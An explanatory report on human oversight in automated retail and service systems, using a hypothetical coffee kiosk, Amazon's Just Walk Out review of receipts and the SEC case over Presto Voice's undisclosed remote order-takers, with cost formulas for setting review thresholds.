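# Human-in-the-loop design for personalised AI retail and service machines

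## What a human in the loop does in a shop or service machine

Personalised retail and service machines take orders, charge for goods, recommend products or deal with complaints, and they adapt the offer, price, answer or product to each customer based on data or inferences about that person. Automated selling without personalisation dates back to at least the first century, when Hero of Alexandria built a machine that released holy water for a coin, according to a Communications of the ACM article on modern vending machines.

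Kanebo Cosmetics, a Tokyo company, put a camera on a vending machine for its KATE make-up brand. Software analyses the customer's face and suggests four eye-shadow colours, and the machine prints a sheet for the customer to take to a sales assistant. A voice ordering system, such as those in restaurant drive-throughs, turns speech into items on a bill and may suggest an extra item. A recommender ranks a shop's goods for each visitor based on what they have bought or looked at.

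Many shop and service machines depend on a human in the loop, meaning a person who can approve, finish, check or change what an automated system does in individual cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the phrase just as broadly, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. This breadth causes confusion. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the phrase covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They would reserve it for a person without whom the process produces no result. Few shop arrangements fit that definition neatly, and a single purchase can involve several arrangements.

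### Where a person can stand

A hypothetical coffee kiosk in a railway station recognises regular customers by their payment cards and records what they drink. It takes spoken orders, makes the coffee, charges the card and answers complaints in a chat window. Ana, a regular customer, nearly always buys a latte with oat milk.

Suppose Ana writes that the kiosk charged her for coffees she never bought, and asks for 30 dollars back. The software may refund up to 5 dollars by itself, but must wait for the manager to approve more. This is an approval gate, a point at which the system must stop until a person agrees to the action. The firm could instead let the refund go out after ten minutes unless the manager blocks it, so Ana would get her money even if the manager was at lunch. Baum and Laux think this is a different kind of control, and call the required approval a gate and the chance to veto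 a switch.

Gates matter most where the machine runs on an AI agent, a language model that takes a series of actions by itself, using tools and a goal that a developer has given it. A firm can set gates in advance for certain actions, or let the coordinating software request a review when it detects something unusual, such as a rising bill. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes both approaches and warns that review can get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, where people keep clicking but stop paying attention to what they approve. A manager who approves every refund still meets the software's requirement for approval, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate provides no oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine.

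A takeover happens while Ana is standing at the machine. A train pulls in as she orders, the software can recognise little of what she says, and a worker in a distant office listens and completes the order in real time. To decide when to call on the worker, the software needs an estimate of its own certainty and a confidence threshold, the level below which it sends a case to a person. Where a firm sets that threshold depends on what errors and workers cost. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may detect high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a mechanism for passing the case on. Other machines refuse the sale instead of calling on a worker. Communications of the ACM describes a vending machine for age-restricted goods that compares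 the buyer's face with the photograph on an identity card. If the result is uncertain, the machine rejects the purchase, and the buyer can try again or take the money back.

Review means checking a machine's decision after the machine has made it but while someone can still correct it. For example, a camera over the counter counts the cups, and an employee watches the clip to see whether Ana took one coffee or two before the firm charges her card that evening. According to Baum and Laux, whether the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect matters more than how many hours pass. Somebody who reads last month's chat logs can improve next month's answers but can do little for the customer who got a bad one.

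The firm also sells beans by post. The software recommends a roast based on Ana's record, and the employee who packs the bag can override it by choosing a different one. The employee may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the last delivery of the recommended roast was stale. It is easy to give employees this power, but uncertain whether it helps. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which deals with the public sector, concluded that, on most of the evidence, the power to override does not improve outcomes.

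A handover passes the customer from the machine to a person, either because the customer asks or because one of the machine's rules requires it. For example, Ana may type that she wants to talk to somebody, or the kiosk may have a rule that sends every message about an allergy to staff. After a handover Ana is talking to a person, whereas during a takeover she may never learn that a person stepped in.

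Ana can also correct the machine, by cancelling a drink before it pours or deleting oat milk from her record. She knows better than anyone what she wanted, and the firm doesn't pay her for the work. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity by people whom an organisation has designated and trained for it, so corrections by a customer like Ana don't count. Mitchell and colleagues find that users of AI agents, like Ana, have to both use the system and check it, pursuing their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe.

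### What the person is there for

Mitchell and colleagues trace the human in the loop to separate traditions. In aviation, the person is meant to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise grave actions; and in machine learning, to provide input that trains the model. In a shop, the corresponding purposes are to get the transaction right, bear responsibility, and produce training data. One worker may serve all three purposes in the same few seconds, which makes them easy to confuse.

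The right outcome for a customer can differ from the right label for training a model. A label is the correct answer that a person attaches to an example so that engineers can train or test a model on it. Suppose the kiosk has run out of oat milk, and the worker who takes over Ana's order agrees on soy with her. Soy is the right order, but the correct speech recognition label for her first request is "oat". If the firm feeds its sales records straight into training, it teaches the model to transcribe "oat" as "soy". A good label may require someone to listen again more slowly, which doesn't help Ana because she has already left.

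Getting the transaction right also involves several jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes plain errors, rules that are sound in general but wrong for the case at hand, and systematic bias. At a kiosk, these might be a misheard order, a refund limit that shouldn't apply to a customer the machine has scalded, and speech software that fails more often with certain accents. An employee who looks at one order at a time can correct the misheard order or waive the limit, but will rarely notice that the software fails more often with some accents than others.

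A human in the loop can also take responsibility for the outcome, which Crootof and colleagues accept if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They call someone who lacks these a "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who takes the blame for a result she could not change. A kiosk manager who must approve two hundred refunds an hour under her own name is in that position. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automatically demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

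A reviewer employed by the shop, such as a refund clerk, does not necessarily take the customer's side. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, in which employees tended to put the company's interests above fairness.

### What would show that it works

A reviewer's effect on accuracy depends on both the errors she corrects and the errors she introduces. Suppose a kiosk takes 1,000 orders and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these but also wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct orders, or 2 percent, leaving 29 orders wrong. If she had wrongly changed 5 percent of the correct orders, she would have added about 48 errors and left about 58 orders wrong, more than the 50 without a reviewer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight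 as a signal detection problem, in which misses and false alarms have to be considered together.

In the first version of the example, the intervention rate, the share of transactions in which a person acted, is 5.9 percent. It would be the same if all 59 interventions had spoiled correct orders. The rate also depends on which people and actions the firm counts. The firm may or may not count an employee who watches a clip and leaves the charge unchanged, or Ana when she cancels a drink.

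Misses and false alarms also differ in price. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the sum:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate)

The checkers in that study were language models, but the same arithmetic applies to human checkers. When the models received a detailed record of how an answer was produced, their misses fell from 1.4 percent to zero and their false alarms rose from 39 to 60 percent. On a sample that was half correct and half flawed, this change was worthwhile only if a miss was about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. At a kiosk that gets 95 percent of orders right, a miss would have to be nearly 300 times as bad. That might be true of nut syrup in an allergic customer's cup, but not of a missing lid.

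Human review adds delay and wage costs. A reviewer can count the cups in a clip in seconds, but a disputed refund takes judgment, and the EDPS asks organisations to allow time according to the kind of decision. Staff can also cost more than the firm planned. *Beyond Replacement* (Kunz, Sajtos and Flavián, 2025), a service research review compiled partly with AI tools, reports that staff workloads can rise when a firm discloses that humans are involved, because customers then expect more.

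The pair's result also has to be compared with what the machine and the person would each achieve alone. If the kiosk's reviewer would have got 25 orders wrong without the software, then the pair, with 29 wrong, did better than the machine but worse than she would have done alone. Gaube and colleagues treat doing better than either alone as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) that combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two. A person can still greatly reduce the errors of a bad machine. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system accuse claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong where the system had acted alone, and 44 percent where a person had reviewed them. Even with that improvement, the state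 wrongly accused thousands of people whose cases a person had nominally checked.

### Why errors get past the person

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form, in which people do not look at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The kiosk's reviewer shows the weak form if she confirms two coffees without playing the clip, and the strong form if she plays it, sees one cup and still confirms two. Expertise does not reliably prevent the bias. The EDPS reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Where the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable,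 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine had used online crowd workers with little stake in the answer. A remote worker who clears kiosk orders under time pressure does the job for a living, but has the same reasons to hurry as a crowd worker. Romeo and Conti found in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2026) that explanations of the machine's output often fail to help, but that more effort at verification reduces complacency.

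Personalisation makes checking even harder. When Ana orders aloud from a menu, the reviewer can compare the drink with the recording. When the kiosk recognises her card and starts her usual latte, the drink is correct only if she wanted it this morning, which the reviewer often cannot know. Ana's record cannot resolve this, because the machine based its guess on the same record, so the latte will look plausible to anyone who consults it. Baum and Laux note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form their judgment apart from the system or through it.

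*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people try out language models, offers a little direct evidence that people find it hard to judge answers for a user unlike themselves. Annotators who compared answers to coding requests from such a user's viewpoint called the work difficult, and several admitted to skimming the longer answers. On personalised requests, pairs of judges agreed 40 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa was −0.17, where zero means agreement no better than chance. These figures come from only 24 items with widely scattered results, so they only weakly support the point, though it is plausible anyway.

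Asking the customer helps, but the answers aren't always reliable and are hard to check. Ana may tap "perfect" only because her train is leaving. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels of the emotion in a text with the writers' own. The researchers kept the writers' labels even when they looked spurious, because nobody else can verify what a writer felt.

Ana can check much of her purchase herself, including the number of cups, the amount charged and any ingredient she told the kiosk to avoid. A personalised price is harder to check, because if the kiosk offers her a latte for $4.20, nothing in her transaction shows that the next customer pays $3.50. Gaube and colleagues assign questions of fairness between groups to people who monitor many decisions in aggregate over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained.

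## Amazon's Just Walk Out: checking purchases after the shopper has left

Just Walk Out is Amazon's technology for shops without checkouts. Customers take what they want from the shelves and leave, and software uses data from cameras and sensors to work out what each of them owes. If the result for a visit is uncertain, an employee may check the footage before Amazon issues the receipt. The customer has gone by then, but Amazon can still correct the charge.

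The technology involves little personalisation. It bills each customer individually but doesn't need data on their past purchases or preferences. The reviewer has to answer a factual question, such as whether a shopper left with one yogurt or two, and can do so from good footage. A receipt is therefore much easier to check than the coffee kiosk's prediction that Ana wants her usual latte.

### How the software builds a basket

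At the entrance, the shopper presents a payment card or, in some places, a palm or an employee badge. According to Amazon (2024), the software links the shopper to that payment method and assigns a numeric code that lasts until the shopper leaves. A shopper who returns later gets a new code.

Ceiling cameras track where each shopper is and where their hands are relative to the goods. When a shopper picks up a product, the software adds it to a virtual cart, and removes it if the shopper puts it back. Chewing gum and lipstick are hard for the cameras to see, so weight sensors in the shelf register when somebody lifts one. The software combines the camera and weight data, which Amazon calls sensor fusion. If several people enter on one card, the software tracks each of them and produces a joint receipt. Gérard Medioni, who led the research team, recalls a tour bus of 90 people shopping on a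 single card.

Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) describes how earlier versions did this work in sequence, using separate components to detect that a shopper had touched something, track the item, identify the product and count how many the shopper took. An early mistake can affect every later step. If the software attributes a hand to the wrong person, it can identify the yogurt correctly and still charge someone else for it. Amazon acknowledged in July 2024 that when bad lighting or another shopper obscured a camera's view, the software could take a long time to reach a confident answer, and engineers sometimes had to retrain the model by hand.

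Amazon was then replacing the sequence with a single model built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The model combines video, weight readings, a three-dimensional map of the shop and catalogue pictures to update each shopper's receipt as they move around. In Amazon's example, a shopper picks up and puts down several yogurts while another customer reaches for the same one and the freezer door fogs up. The shelf's weight sensors can then supply information the cameras miss. GeekWire attended a demonstration with similar scenes, but Amazon staged it. Neither of Amazon's announcements gives an error rate for the old system or the new one.

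### The people behind the receipt

Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, asked Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president, what the staff behind the system do. Much of their work is labelling footage of past visits with who took what, to train the model. They also check a small sample of visits before the customers get their receipts because, Kumar said, the system can't audit itself. The software gives each result a confidence score, and below a certain threshold, he said, "maybe somebody should verify it".

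If the software's confidence is above the threshold, the receipt normally goes out automatically. If confidence is too low, an employee looks at the recording and confirms or corrects the list of items before the receipt goes out. Kumar said that the vast majority of receipts involve no person, but he declined to give a percentage.

Amazon's public statements have focused on whether anyone watches shoppers live. A spokesperson told PYMNTS, for *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Pivot*, that the idea of reviewers in India doing so was "misleading and inaccurate". In an April 2024 blog post, Amazon also denied that employees watch live video to produce receipts, and described their job as labelling. Neither denial rules out checks on recorded video before a receipt goes out. In a statement quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, Amazon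 acknowledged such checks, saying that employees may validate "a small minority of shopping visits" where the software can't determine the purchases with complete confidence.

A delay like this gives reviewers time to replay a clip, time that the remote workers who complete drive-through orders for Presto Voice don't have. It can also leave customers waiting. Retail Insight Network's *Just Walk Out is a dud, but Amazon is persevering* (2024) reports that charges and receipts took hours to arrive. Human review was part of the reason, according to a passage from the original news report that Hacker News commenter burningChrome copied from Ars Technica. The quotation is third-hand, but it fits Kumar's account of people checking visits before Amazon sends a receipt.

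### Seven hundred reviews per thousand sales

The dispute over how much these people do began in May 2023 with *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, an article in the technology news site The Information. Its reporter, Theo Wayt, wrote that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50. On these figures, the review rate was 14 to 35 times the target. Retail Insight Network quotes the sentence with the date "mid-May 2022", while *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, has "mid-2022".

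The report attracted little notice until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the technology from its large American grocery shops. In a second article for The Information, Wayt wrote that chatbots were still new and amazing in 2023, and Amazon could compare Just Walk Out to magic without much challenge. A year later, he wrote, online commentators were looking for AI products to tear down. He repeated his earlier report that more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling images and videos and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged both kinds of work.

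As the story spread, other outlets changed it. Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion* quotes Gizmodo's claim that the cashiers had moved off-site and "watched you as you shopped". Gizmodo's *Amazon Fresh ‘Just Walk Out’* reported the 700 reviews as roughly 70 percent of customers. Outsource Accelerator wrote that workers verified up to 700 of every 1,000 sales.

Reviews per sale and the share of sales reviewed are different quantities. If employees reviewed 700 of 1,000 sales once each, the share would be 70 percent. If they reviewed 100 sales seven times each, perhaps once for every doubtful item, it would be 10 percent. Two employees might also check the same clip. The original figure is therefore consistent with any share up to 70 percent, and the outlets that reported 70 percent presented the maximum as the actual share.

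Kumar's response to the figure is hard to interpret, partly because Del Rey asked him about the altered version, in which people were involved in 700 of every 1,000 sessions. Kumar said that 700 sounded high and was "probably a combination". He agreed that Amazon had annotated a significant portion of the early transactions in its large shops, but said that this was for training and did not happen while the software was generating receipts. If the 700 included these annotations, the number of customers whose receipts waited for a person would be even smaller. This is possible but unproven, because the sentence from The Information doesn't define a review.

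Jon Jenkins, the Amazon executive who ran the technology, went further. He told Forrester for *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* that claims of extensive human work, including the 1,000 employees in India, had "no factual basis". He acknowledged some manual work when a new type of shop opens, for example to teach the model to distinguish two similar cans on one shelf. His account is hard to reconcile with Kumar's description of annotating a significant portion of visits in the large shops, or with Amazon's acknowledgement to The Information.

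People most likely did a great deal of work on the footage in 2022, especially footage from the new large shops, and worked from recordings. It is unknown how many customers' receipts a person checked before Amazon sent them. The claim of "a small minority" can't be tested either, because Amazon has never said how small.

### When a review is worth its cost

Amazon's target of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales raises the question of how many there should be. A firm can work this out from four quantities. Let *p* be the software's confidence that a receipt is right, *E* the cost of a wrong receipt, *R* the cost of one review, and *d* the chance that a reviewer who sees a wrong receipt fixes it. If nobody reviews the visit, the expected cost is:

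(1 − p) × E

If somebody does, the firm pays for the review and still bears the cost of any error the reviewer misses:

R + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × E

Review is the cheaper choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

(1 − p) × d × E > R

As an invented example, suppose a wrong receipt costs $5 in refunds, lost goods and annoyed customers, a review costs $0.25, and reviewers fix 90 percent of the errors they see. If p is the software's confidence that a receipt is correct, a review saves (1 − p) × $4.50 on average. This exceeds the $0.25 cost when the chance of an error is above about 5.6 percent, so the firm should send a visit to a person when the software's confidence is below about 94.4 percent.

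If the reviewers fix only half of the errors, the threshold falls to 90 percent. A firm that discovers its reviewers are careless should therefore send them fewer cases if the cost per review stays the same, since each review is worth less. It would do better to find out why they miss so many errors. Amazon's statements about its reviewers don't give a value for *d*. A firm could measure it by mixing in test clips for which it knows the right answer and has put a wrong one on the draft receipt.

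The threshold also depends on the cost of an error and the cost of a review. In a shop that sells team shirts, where a wrong receipt costs $60, the firm should review anything below about 99.5 percent. If the clips are long and each review costs $1, the threshold for a $5 error drops to about 78 percent. A firm that delays receipts for hours should include customers' irritation in *R*.

One thing missing from the formula is the harm a reviewer can do to a correct receipt. Let *f* be the chance that she wrongly changes one, and suppose this costs as much as any other error. The condition becomes:

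(1 − p) × d × E − p × f × E > R

With the original figures and *f* at 2 percent, the threshold falls from 94.4 to about 92.4 percent.

Whoever defines *E* chooses whose costs to include. An extra sandwich on the bill costs the shop nothing unless the shopper notices and asks for a refund. A firm that counted only its own losses would therefore give overcharges a lower *E* than undercharges, and would direct its reviewers towards the mistakes that favour customers.

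The rule also helps explain why large grocery purchases are difficult. Suppose the software gets each item right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent. A receipt with two items is entirely right 98 percent of the time, but a receipt with 40 items only 67 percent. At a threshold of 94.4 percent, the small basket goes through automatically and the large one goes to a person, who also has far more footage to watch. A firm can reduce that work by applying the threshold to each item, so that the reviewer sees only the doubtful moments. One sale might then produce several reviews, so 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could cover fewer than 700 customers' purchases.

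### Why the confidence figure has to be right

All of this assumes that *p* is well calibrated. For example, among all the visits to which the software assigns 95 percent confidence, about 95 percent of the receipts should be right. A model can be accurate overall and still be badly calibrated, in which case the threshold sends the wrong visits to reviewers. The table gives the costs for groups of 1,000 visits, using the invented figures above ($5 per error, $0.25 per review and reviewers who fix 90 percent of errors).

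| Software's confidence | Receipts actually right | Cost without review | Cost if people review all 1,000 | Result of a 94.4% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | $150 | $265 | No review, which is the cheaper choice |
| 97% | 88% | $600 | $310 | No review, which wastes $290 |
| 90% | 98% | $100 | $260 | Review, which wastes $160 |

Overconfidence, in the middle row, is the more worrying problem because nothing draws attention to it. The receipts go out without human review, so the intervention rate would look excellent, and only shoppers who check their bills could find the errors.

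A model's calibration can get worse when a shop changes. A model trained on one arrangement of shelves may still give high confidence scores after staff move the shelves and add products, even though it makes more mistakes. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to layout and products at the Fresh grocery shops would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out.

To find errors in visits that the software rated with high confidence, a firm has to check some of those visits. The sample Kumar described is useful for this if Amazon draws it at random from all visits, which he didn't specify. The sample also has to be fairly large. If employees check 300 high-confidence visits and find three errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

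Careless reviewers also distort the audit. In the middle row of the table, 12 percent of the receipts are wrong. Auditors who notice only half of the errors would report 6 percent, and the firm would conclude that the software was 94 percent accurate. That is above the 90 percent threshold for reviewers this unreliable, so the firm would leave these visits unreviewed. But the software's true accuracy is 88 percent, so review would still be worth its cost.

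### Choosing which footage to label

When an employee determines that a shopper took one strawberry yogurt and put two others back, the shop can use that answer to label the footage. For most visits, unlike Ana's soy order at the kiosk, the right receipt is also the right label. But if the shop cancels a correct charge to placate a customer, it should keep the cancellation out of the training data, or the model will be trained as if she never took the item.

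A receipt alone is a limited label because it doesn't show when or where the shopper took something. Kumar said employees may annotate individual frames and make a series of annotations to establish who took what. Amazon's newer model also learns more than ten supporting tasks, such as tracking objects and recognising actions, which need labels too.

Labelling everything would be expensive and mostly useless, since the model learns very little from a thousand clips of somebody taking one bottle of water from an empty shop. Active learning means labelling the examples from which a model is likely to learn most. Kumar's team looked for visits close to the confidence threshold and asked what would have made the software more certain. Kumar said that in the large shops they would label many sessions, run the algorithms, find the gaps, and use them to choose the next batch.

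Amazon has since tried to automate much of this. It describes a "data flywheel" that continually searches for difficult visits, labels them and adds them to the training set. Algorithms do the labelling, with what Amazon calls minimal manual intervention. These visits are a small fraction of shopping, but Amazon considers them the most valuable for training. Its engineers have also generated millions of artificial images and video clips of shoppers. Because they control the artificial shopper's every movement, they know what it took without anyone having to watch the clip.

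Automatic labelling makes the remaining human checks more important, because if the labelling software confuses the same two cans as the model does, training will reinforce the mistake. Amazon doesn't disclose how often people check these labels.

Clips chosen for their difficulty are also a poor measure of how well the system works. Errors are common near the threshold by design, so a firm can infer little about ordinary visits from the error rate there. These clips also exclude the mistakes the system made with confidence. A firm needs a random sample to measure accuracy and a selection of hard cases to improve it. It should record which clips came from which, since both will appear in the accounts as human review.

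### What became of the shops

In April 2024 Amazon announced it was removing Just Walk Out from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. It replaced the system with Dash Carts, trolleys that recognise goods as the customer adds them and display a running total. Kumar said that customers on a big grocery trip wanted to see what they were spending and whether their coupons had worked. Kumar also said that trolleys were cheaper, because their cost grows with the number of shoppers, while Just Walk Out's grows with floor area. Retail Insight Network instead blamed labelling that took too much labour for too little improvement. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) cites experts who suggested that the technology wasn't improving fast enough to be cost-effective. These explanations are compatible, because thin grocery margins leave little to pay for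 either cameras or reviewers.

Amazon gave up the shops themselves in January 2026, with 15 Amazon Go and 57 Amazon Fresh shops due to close (Fortune, 2026). Most had their last day on 1 February, while those in California stayed open longer, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Amazon said it had not found a distinctive enough experience with the right economic model for expansion. It was judging whole shops, including their rents, stock and locations, so the closures are weak evidence about whether human review worked.

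Amazon still sells the technology to other businesses. It counted more than 140 outside locations in April 2024 and over 360, in five countries, by January 2026, plus Just Walk Out shops for employees in more than 40 of its own warehouses. New shops have continued to open. Nation.Cymru's *Principality stadium launches Wales' first checkout-free stores* describes shops in Cardiff that were due to open at a football match on 16 August 2026. In late September, VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported another installation.

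Some newer versions let the customer do part of the checking. Amazon uses lanes that read a radio tag on each item for clothing, because it folds and drapes in ways that confuse cameras. Shoppers used to find out the total only after checkout, but since an update announced in January 2026, a screen in the lane shows them their purchases and the total before they pay. A shopper who sees two shirts on the screen but is holding one can object immediately.

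The same announcement reports 17.7 million shopping sessions and 36.7 million items in a year. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon Just Walk Out solution rethink shows why context matters* gives the period as June 2024 to May 2025. The average is about two items per session, and baskets that small should need few reviews. But Amazon published no review rate with these figures, and the mid-2022 rate is still the only one publicly available. If every session counted as a sale, the mid-2022 rate would mean about 12.4 million reviews a year, and the old target would mean between 354,000 and 885,000.

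## Presto Voice: remote workers completing drive-through orders

A drive-through restaurant can't set a doubtful order aside, as Amazon can with a doubtful receipt. If the software has trouble with an order, somebody has to take over while the driver waits. Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company in San Carlos, California, employed people in the Philippines and India to do this for its ordering system, Presto Voice. Yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the system eliminated human order taking.

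### How an order reached the kitchen

Most public information about the arrangement comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. Its January 2025 order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, describes two versions of the technology that Presto developed itself.

Restaurants began using the original version of Presto Voice in September 2022. When a driver ordered, speech recognition software transcribed the words and displayed the text to a worker abroad, who keyed the order into the restaurant's ordering system. The software then converted the confirmation into speech and played it to the driver. This version couldn't process any order without the worker.

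In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants. It had an extra AI component that could complete some orders alone, but remote workers still had to enter about 70 percent of orders until at least December 2023. In both versions, restaurant employees could step in as a last resort.

According to the SEC, the remote workers worked from the displayed text; the SEC doesn't mention them hearing the driver. A worker who sees only the text can find the right menu button for an oddly phrased request, but would struggle to notice a misheard word. If the software drops the "no" from "no onions", the text still makes sense and the worker orders onions. The driver then has to catch the mistake in the spoken confirmation.

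Presto published no figure for how many errors the remote workers caught. One executive wrote in January 2022 that accuracy could reach 95 percent or more with humans in the loop, but this was an expectation, because Presto was only starting to develop its own technology. The only indirect evidence is Presto's December 2023 disclosure that restaurant staff had to step in on an average of 15 percent of orders, even though a remote worker was already entering all or most orders. Some of these interventions may have had nothing to do with errors, and the figure leaves out wrong orders that nobody noticed.

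### How 95 percent and zero can both be true

Presto advertised "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 percent and a "non-intervention" rate above 95 percent. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff and ignored the remote workers, although both terms suggest that no person was involved. The table illustrates this with 100 invented orders for each version.

| | Original version | Version tested from June 2023 |
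|---|---|---|
| Orders a remote worker entered | 100 | 70 |
| Orders the AI entered | 0 | 30 |
| Orders on which restaurant staff stepped in | 5 | 5 (4 from remote workers, 1 from the AI) |
| "Non-intervention" rate, counting only restaurant staff | 95% | 95% |
| Orders that no person touched | 0% | 29% |

The advertised rate is the same in both columns, although the second system does much more of the work itself. A firm could raise this rate by hiring better remote workers, without changing its software. Neither of the last two rows measures accuracy.

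The staff-only figure helps a restaurant manager decide how many employees to schedule, because it reflects only interruptions to the crew. An investor needs the figure in the bottom row, because a firm that pays a person for every order has costs that grow with its sales. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had assumed that the advertised rates counted interventions by anybody, and learned only in November 2023 that they did not.

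Presto's executives had seen the problem much earlier. In October 2022 one of them warned colleagues against using "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95 percent without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". The advertised figure was also too high by Presto's own definition, since the non-intervention rate averaged 85 percent across all restaurants with its proprietary technology and reached 95 percent at only some of them.

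### The SEC's case

The SEC also objected that Presto had called the voice technology its own in several filings, although every Presto Voice unit in commercial use before September 2022 ran on software from another company, Hi Auto. The completion rates for those units also came from Hi Auto, and Presto hadn't checked them independently.

Presto was trying to change its business at the time: most of its revenue came from tablets that diners use to pay at the table, but it wanted investors to see it as an AI company. It went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, which raised about $55.5 million as part of the deal. Presto raised another $9.5 million in May 2023.

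Presto corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered, reviewed and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70 percent of orders required a human agent. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that everywhere else 100 percent of orders required an agent.

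The SEC found that Presto had broken company reporting rules and the rule against misleading statements in the sale of securities, which can be broken through negligence alone. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to cease and desist from further violations, so no court tested the evidence. The SEC did not fine Presto, citing the company's cooperation and remedial efforts in its summary (SEC, 2025). According to the order, it also considered Presto's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the company's shares in August 2024.

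The case protected investors but did not settle whether a driver should be told that somebody abroad is reading the conversation. The order also does not mention the remote workers' pay, workload or targets.

### How takeovers can train a system

Every order a remote worker enters can serve as a labelled example, since it pairs a driver's words with the items the worker chose. The simplest way to use these examples is to train a model to copy what the worker did, which researchers call behaviour cloning or imitation learning.

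A model trained to copy competent order-takers is weaker at tasks with several steps. These workers rarely mix up an order, so their records contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If the model mistakenly adds onions and the driver says, "No, take those off, I said none," it is likely to make another mistake, because its training data contains hardly any such corrections. The conversation then becomes even less like the ones it was trained on.

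A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an order takes ten steps, the model gets 2 percent of steps wrong in familiar situations, and after its first mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is

(1 − 0.98) + (1 − 0.98²) + … + (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 1.04

A model that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 wrong steps. For small error rates, the first total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the second grows linearly.

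Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, is a training method that addresses this weakness. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011. Applied to a drive-through, it would work like this:

1. Engineers train a first model on orders that people took.
2. The model takes orders, and the engineers record the situations it reaches, including those that its own mistakes created.
3. A person supplies the right action for each of these situations.
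4. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the model on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

Each round adds a situation that the model reached, *s*, and the action that the person supplies, *a\**, to the existing data *D*, giving *D* ∪ {(*s*, *a\**)}. Keeping the old examples matters because a model trained only on recent problem cases could get worse at ordinary orders.

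The person in step 3 doesn't have to be in control. They could read the transcripts that evening and write down what the model should have done at each point, but the model would meanwhile keep making mistakes with real customers. A later variant, HG-DAgger, therefore lets a person watch and take over when they think it necessary, and trains the model on what they do until they hand back control.

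Presto's original version couldn't supply data of this kind because the software never chose the items. No situation resulted from its own choices, so the workers' entries were ordinary demonstrations. The advanced version could have supplied it, because the AI began some orders that a person then finished. The SEC's account doesn't cover whether Presto trained its models on these takeovers. If Presto did, it would have needed to separate corrections from changes of plan, like Ana's switch from oat milk to soy when the kiosk had run out.

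### Did the workers step in too early?

In 2024 Presto's interim chief executive, Gee Lefevre, argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that the remote workers stepped in too often. He said this made the AI look less efficient than it was and limited its ability to learn "because we're curtailing the edge cases", meaning the unusual orders.

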